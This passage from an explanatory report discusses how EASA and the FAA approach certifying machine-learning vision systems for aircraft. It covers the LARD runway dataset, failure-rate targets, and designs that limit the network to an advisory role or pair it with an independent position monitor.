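Comments on the NPA closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 10 September the agency's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular fields such as aircraft certification. EASA (2026) did release a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, where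 the human may be remote or absent.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's annual report (2026), issued in June 2026, lists the standard as under development.

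The FAA decides case by case, whereas EASA prefers to write standards first, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier. The FAA records its decisions in issue papers, which set out how one project will satisfy the existing rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends moving in small steps and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that still learn in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify airborne systems that use AI with confidence.

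| Document | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026, responses pending in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026, not published by 10 September |
| EASA concept paper, draft Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, comments due by 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | In development according to EUROCAE's June 2026 report |
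| FAA guidance | Roadmap of 2024, with issue papers for individual projects |

A developer in the United States may get an opinion on a conditional certificate sooner through the case-by-case route, since an issue paper can address unusual evidence without waiting for a general rule. But accepting that evidence for one aircraft doesn't bind the FAA to accept it for the next, and other developers may never learn the FAA's reasons.

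### Runway images from Google Earth

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public data set from 2023 for training and testing networks that find the runway during an approach. Most of its images are synthetic. A program generates aircraft positions and attitudes around the normal approach path, and Google Earth Studio, an animation tool that uses satellite and aerial photographs, renders the forward view from each. The program calculates where the runway's corners appear in each image from their known coordinates, so nobody has to mark them by hand. LARD also contains frames from videos of real landings, in which people marked the runway by hand.

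The synthetic part has an advantage over most learned generators because its labels follow from the laws of perspective, and its inputs are distances and angles that a reviewer can compare with a real approach. Its weakness is the appearance of its images. The underlying photographs show the ground from above, mostly in clear daylight, so the rendered view won't normally contain lit approach lights or rain on the windscreen, even though crews would most like help finding the runway in those conditions.

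If one detector scored lower on the real frames than on the synthetic ones, the difference would be hard to interpret. The two parts may show different airports, and the videos come from various cameras, with compression and reflections unrelated to how Google Earth draws a runway. Hand-marked corners are also less exact than calculated ones, so a detector can lose points even when it has found the runway. Equal scores would also be inconclusive, because a network can reach the same score on two sets of images while failing in different conditions.

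A better comparison would render each real frame again from the same position. Landing videos rarely come with a record of the aircraft's position or the camera's lens, so an engineer would have to estimate the position from the picture, which is imprecise. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 3 kilometres away, spans about 0.86°. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60°, it takes up about 27 pixels. A one-pixel error in marking the runway's width changes the calculated distance by about 110 metres. Using the runway's length as well would help, but it is also hard to measure because it looks foreshortened from an approach.

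This limits how well the real frames can support an adequacy claim, which requires a generated image that shows the same state as the real one. The frames are still useful for finding faults and for the graded testing that Brat describes. A team could test first on synthetic views of familiar airports, then on synthetic views of new ones, and then on real frames in good weather and in bad. To estimate ε, the probability that a real image lies too far from every generated one, the team would need footage from an aircraft that recorded its own position.

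For a proof, the team would also have to train a generator on the LARD images and give it to the verifier, because a verifier can't analyse Google Earth. The adequacy argument would then have to cover the difference between the generator and the rendering, as well as that between the rendering and the camera. The LARD images are also far larger than the 128-pixel images in the taxiing proof.

### Failure-rate targets and the evidence so far

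For large aeroplanes, the authorities set a limit on each kind of failure according to its effect. The developer also assigns a development assurance level to the function, which determines how rigorous the work on its software must be.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour, on average | Usual assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A |
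| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C |

A single failure must not have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely it is. The FAA's traditional limit for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁶ for the smallest class of general aviation aircraft.

Developers of conventional software have never had to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ by testing, which would be impractical. Under DO-178C, they follow the process for the software's level and don't assign it a failure probability. The authority accepts that software with traceable requirements, reviewed code and thorough tests is good enough for its role. A learned network can't fully benefit from this approach because it lacks that traceability. EASA therefore asks for measured evidence of generalization,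 but extreme targets are hardest to meet with this kind of evidence.

The evidence for image generators falls far short of these figures. For the taxiing generator, even the most favourable reading of the 1,002 held-out simulator images left up to a 12% chance that a single crossing would include an uncovered image. Running off a runway at 5 m/s would probably count as a major failure at worst. If there were one crossing per flight hour and every uncovered image led to an excursion, the 12% bound would be about 12,000 times the limit for a major failure. The catastrophic limit would apply to a network that guided a landing, and the same bound would be about 120 million times that limit.

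The true rates could be far lower than these bounds, but the certificate can't provide the evidence for that.

### Advice to a pilot

One option is to give the network a less critical job. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that it is deliberately "limiting the criticality level of AI systems" at first. If the network only draws a box around the runway on a display, and a pilot flies the approach, a missed runway may be a minor nuisance. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers and that opaque systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The head of training at one flight school says EASA doesn't expect to approve anything above Level 1 before 2035.

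If the function is less critical, the developer needs a lower value of ε for the generator, perhaps one that a few thousand well-chosen landings can support. But the lower classification depends on the pilot noticing when the box is wrong. This is easy on a clear day, but in haze the pilot may look at the display because the runway is hard to see, and a high-confidence box around a parallel taxiway could be worse than no box. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". An advisory function therefore still needs coverage evidence for poor visibility, unless the system switches itself off in those conditions.

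### An independent monitor

The other way is to let the network steer while a separate system monitors it. For landing, a monitor could compare the network's estimates with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and trigger a go-around if they disagree. Unlike the monitor derived from the taxiing controller's own commands, this one would have information about the aircraft's actual position. Engineers could program it conventionally and qualify it under DO-178C.

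As an invented example, suppose the monitor misses one dangerous error in 100,000, independently of the camera. To keep accidents below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the network can then make one dangerous error per 10,000 flight hours, or per 5,000 landings if there is a landing every two hours. If every landing with an uncovered image counts as a dangerous error, about 15,000 independent landings without such an image would support the claim with 95% confidence. Without the monitor, it would take 1.5 billion. Twenty aircraft that each land four times a day would complete 15,000 landings in a little over six months. An airline could run a programme this large, although it would miss half the seasons.

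The monitor also satisfies the rule against single failures. Two cameras with copies of the same network wouldn't, because glare that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too. The monitor can also reduce the rigour required of the network, which makes a limit on the criticality of AI systems less of an obstacle. Under ARP4754, the usual standard for developing aircraft systems, if a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, a developer may build one to level A and the other to level C.

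All of this depends on the network and the monitor being independent. If engineers used satellite positions to label the network's training images, an error in the runway's surveyed position would affect both, and their outputs would still agree. As in taxiing, a correct alarm can also come too late. An aircraft on approach at 70 m/s covers 350 metres in five seconds, and keeps sinking for a moment after the engines respond. The developer would have to set a height below which the system no longer relies on a go-around, and support the network's accuracy below that height in some other way.

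Both designs would let the developer collect better evidence while the aircraft is in service. According to mefby, EASA's draft Issue 03 allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather data. During ordinary landings, the aircraft could record its camera images together with its position and attitude, which internet videos lack. The developer could then search for the closest generated image of the same state and count the landings with no generated image within r.
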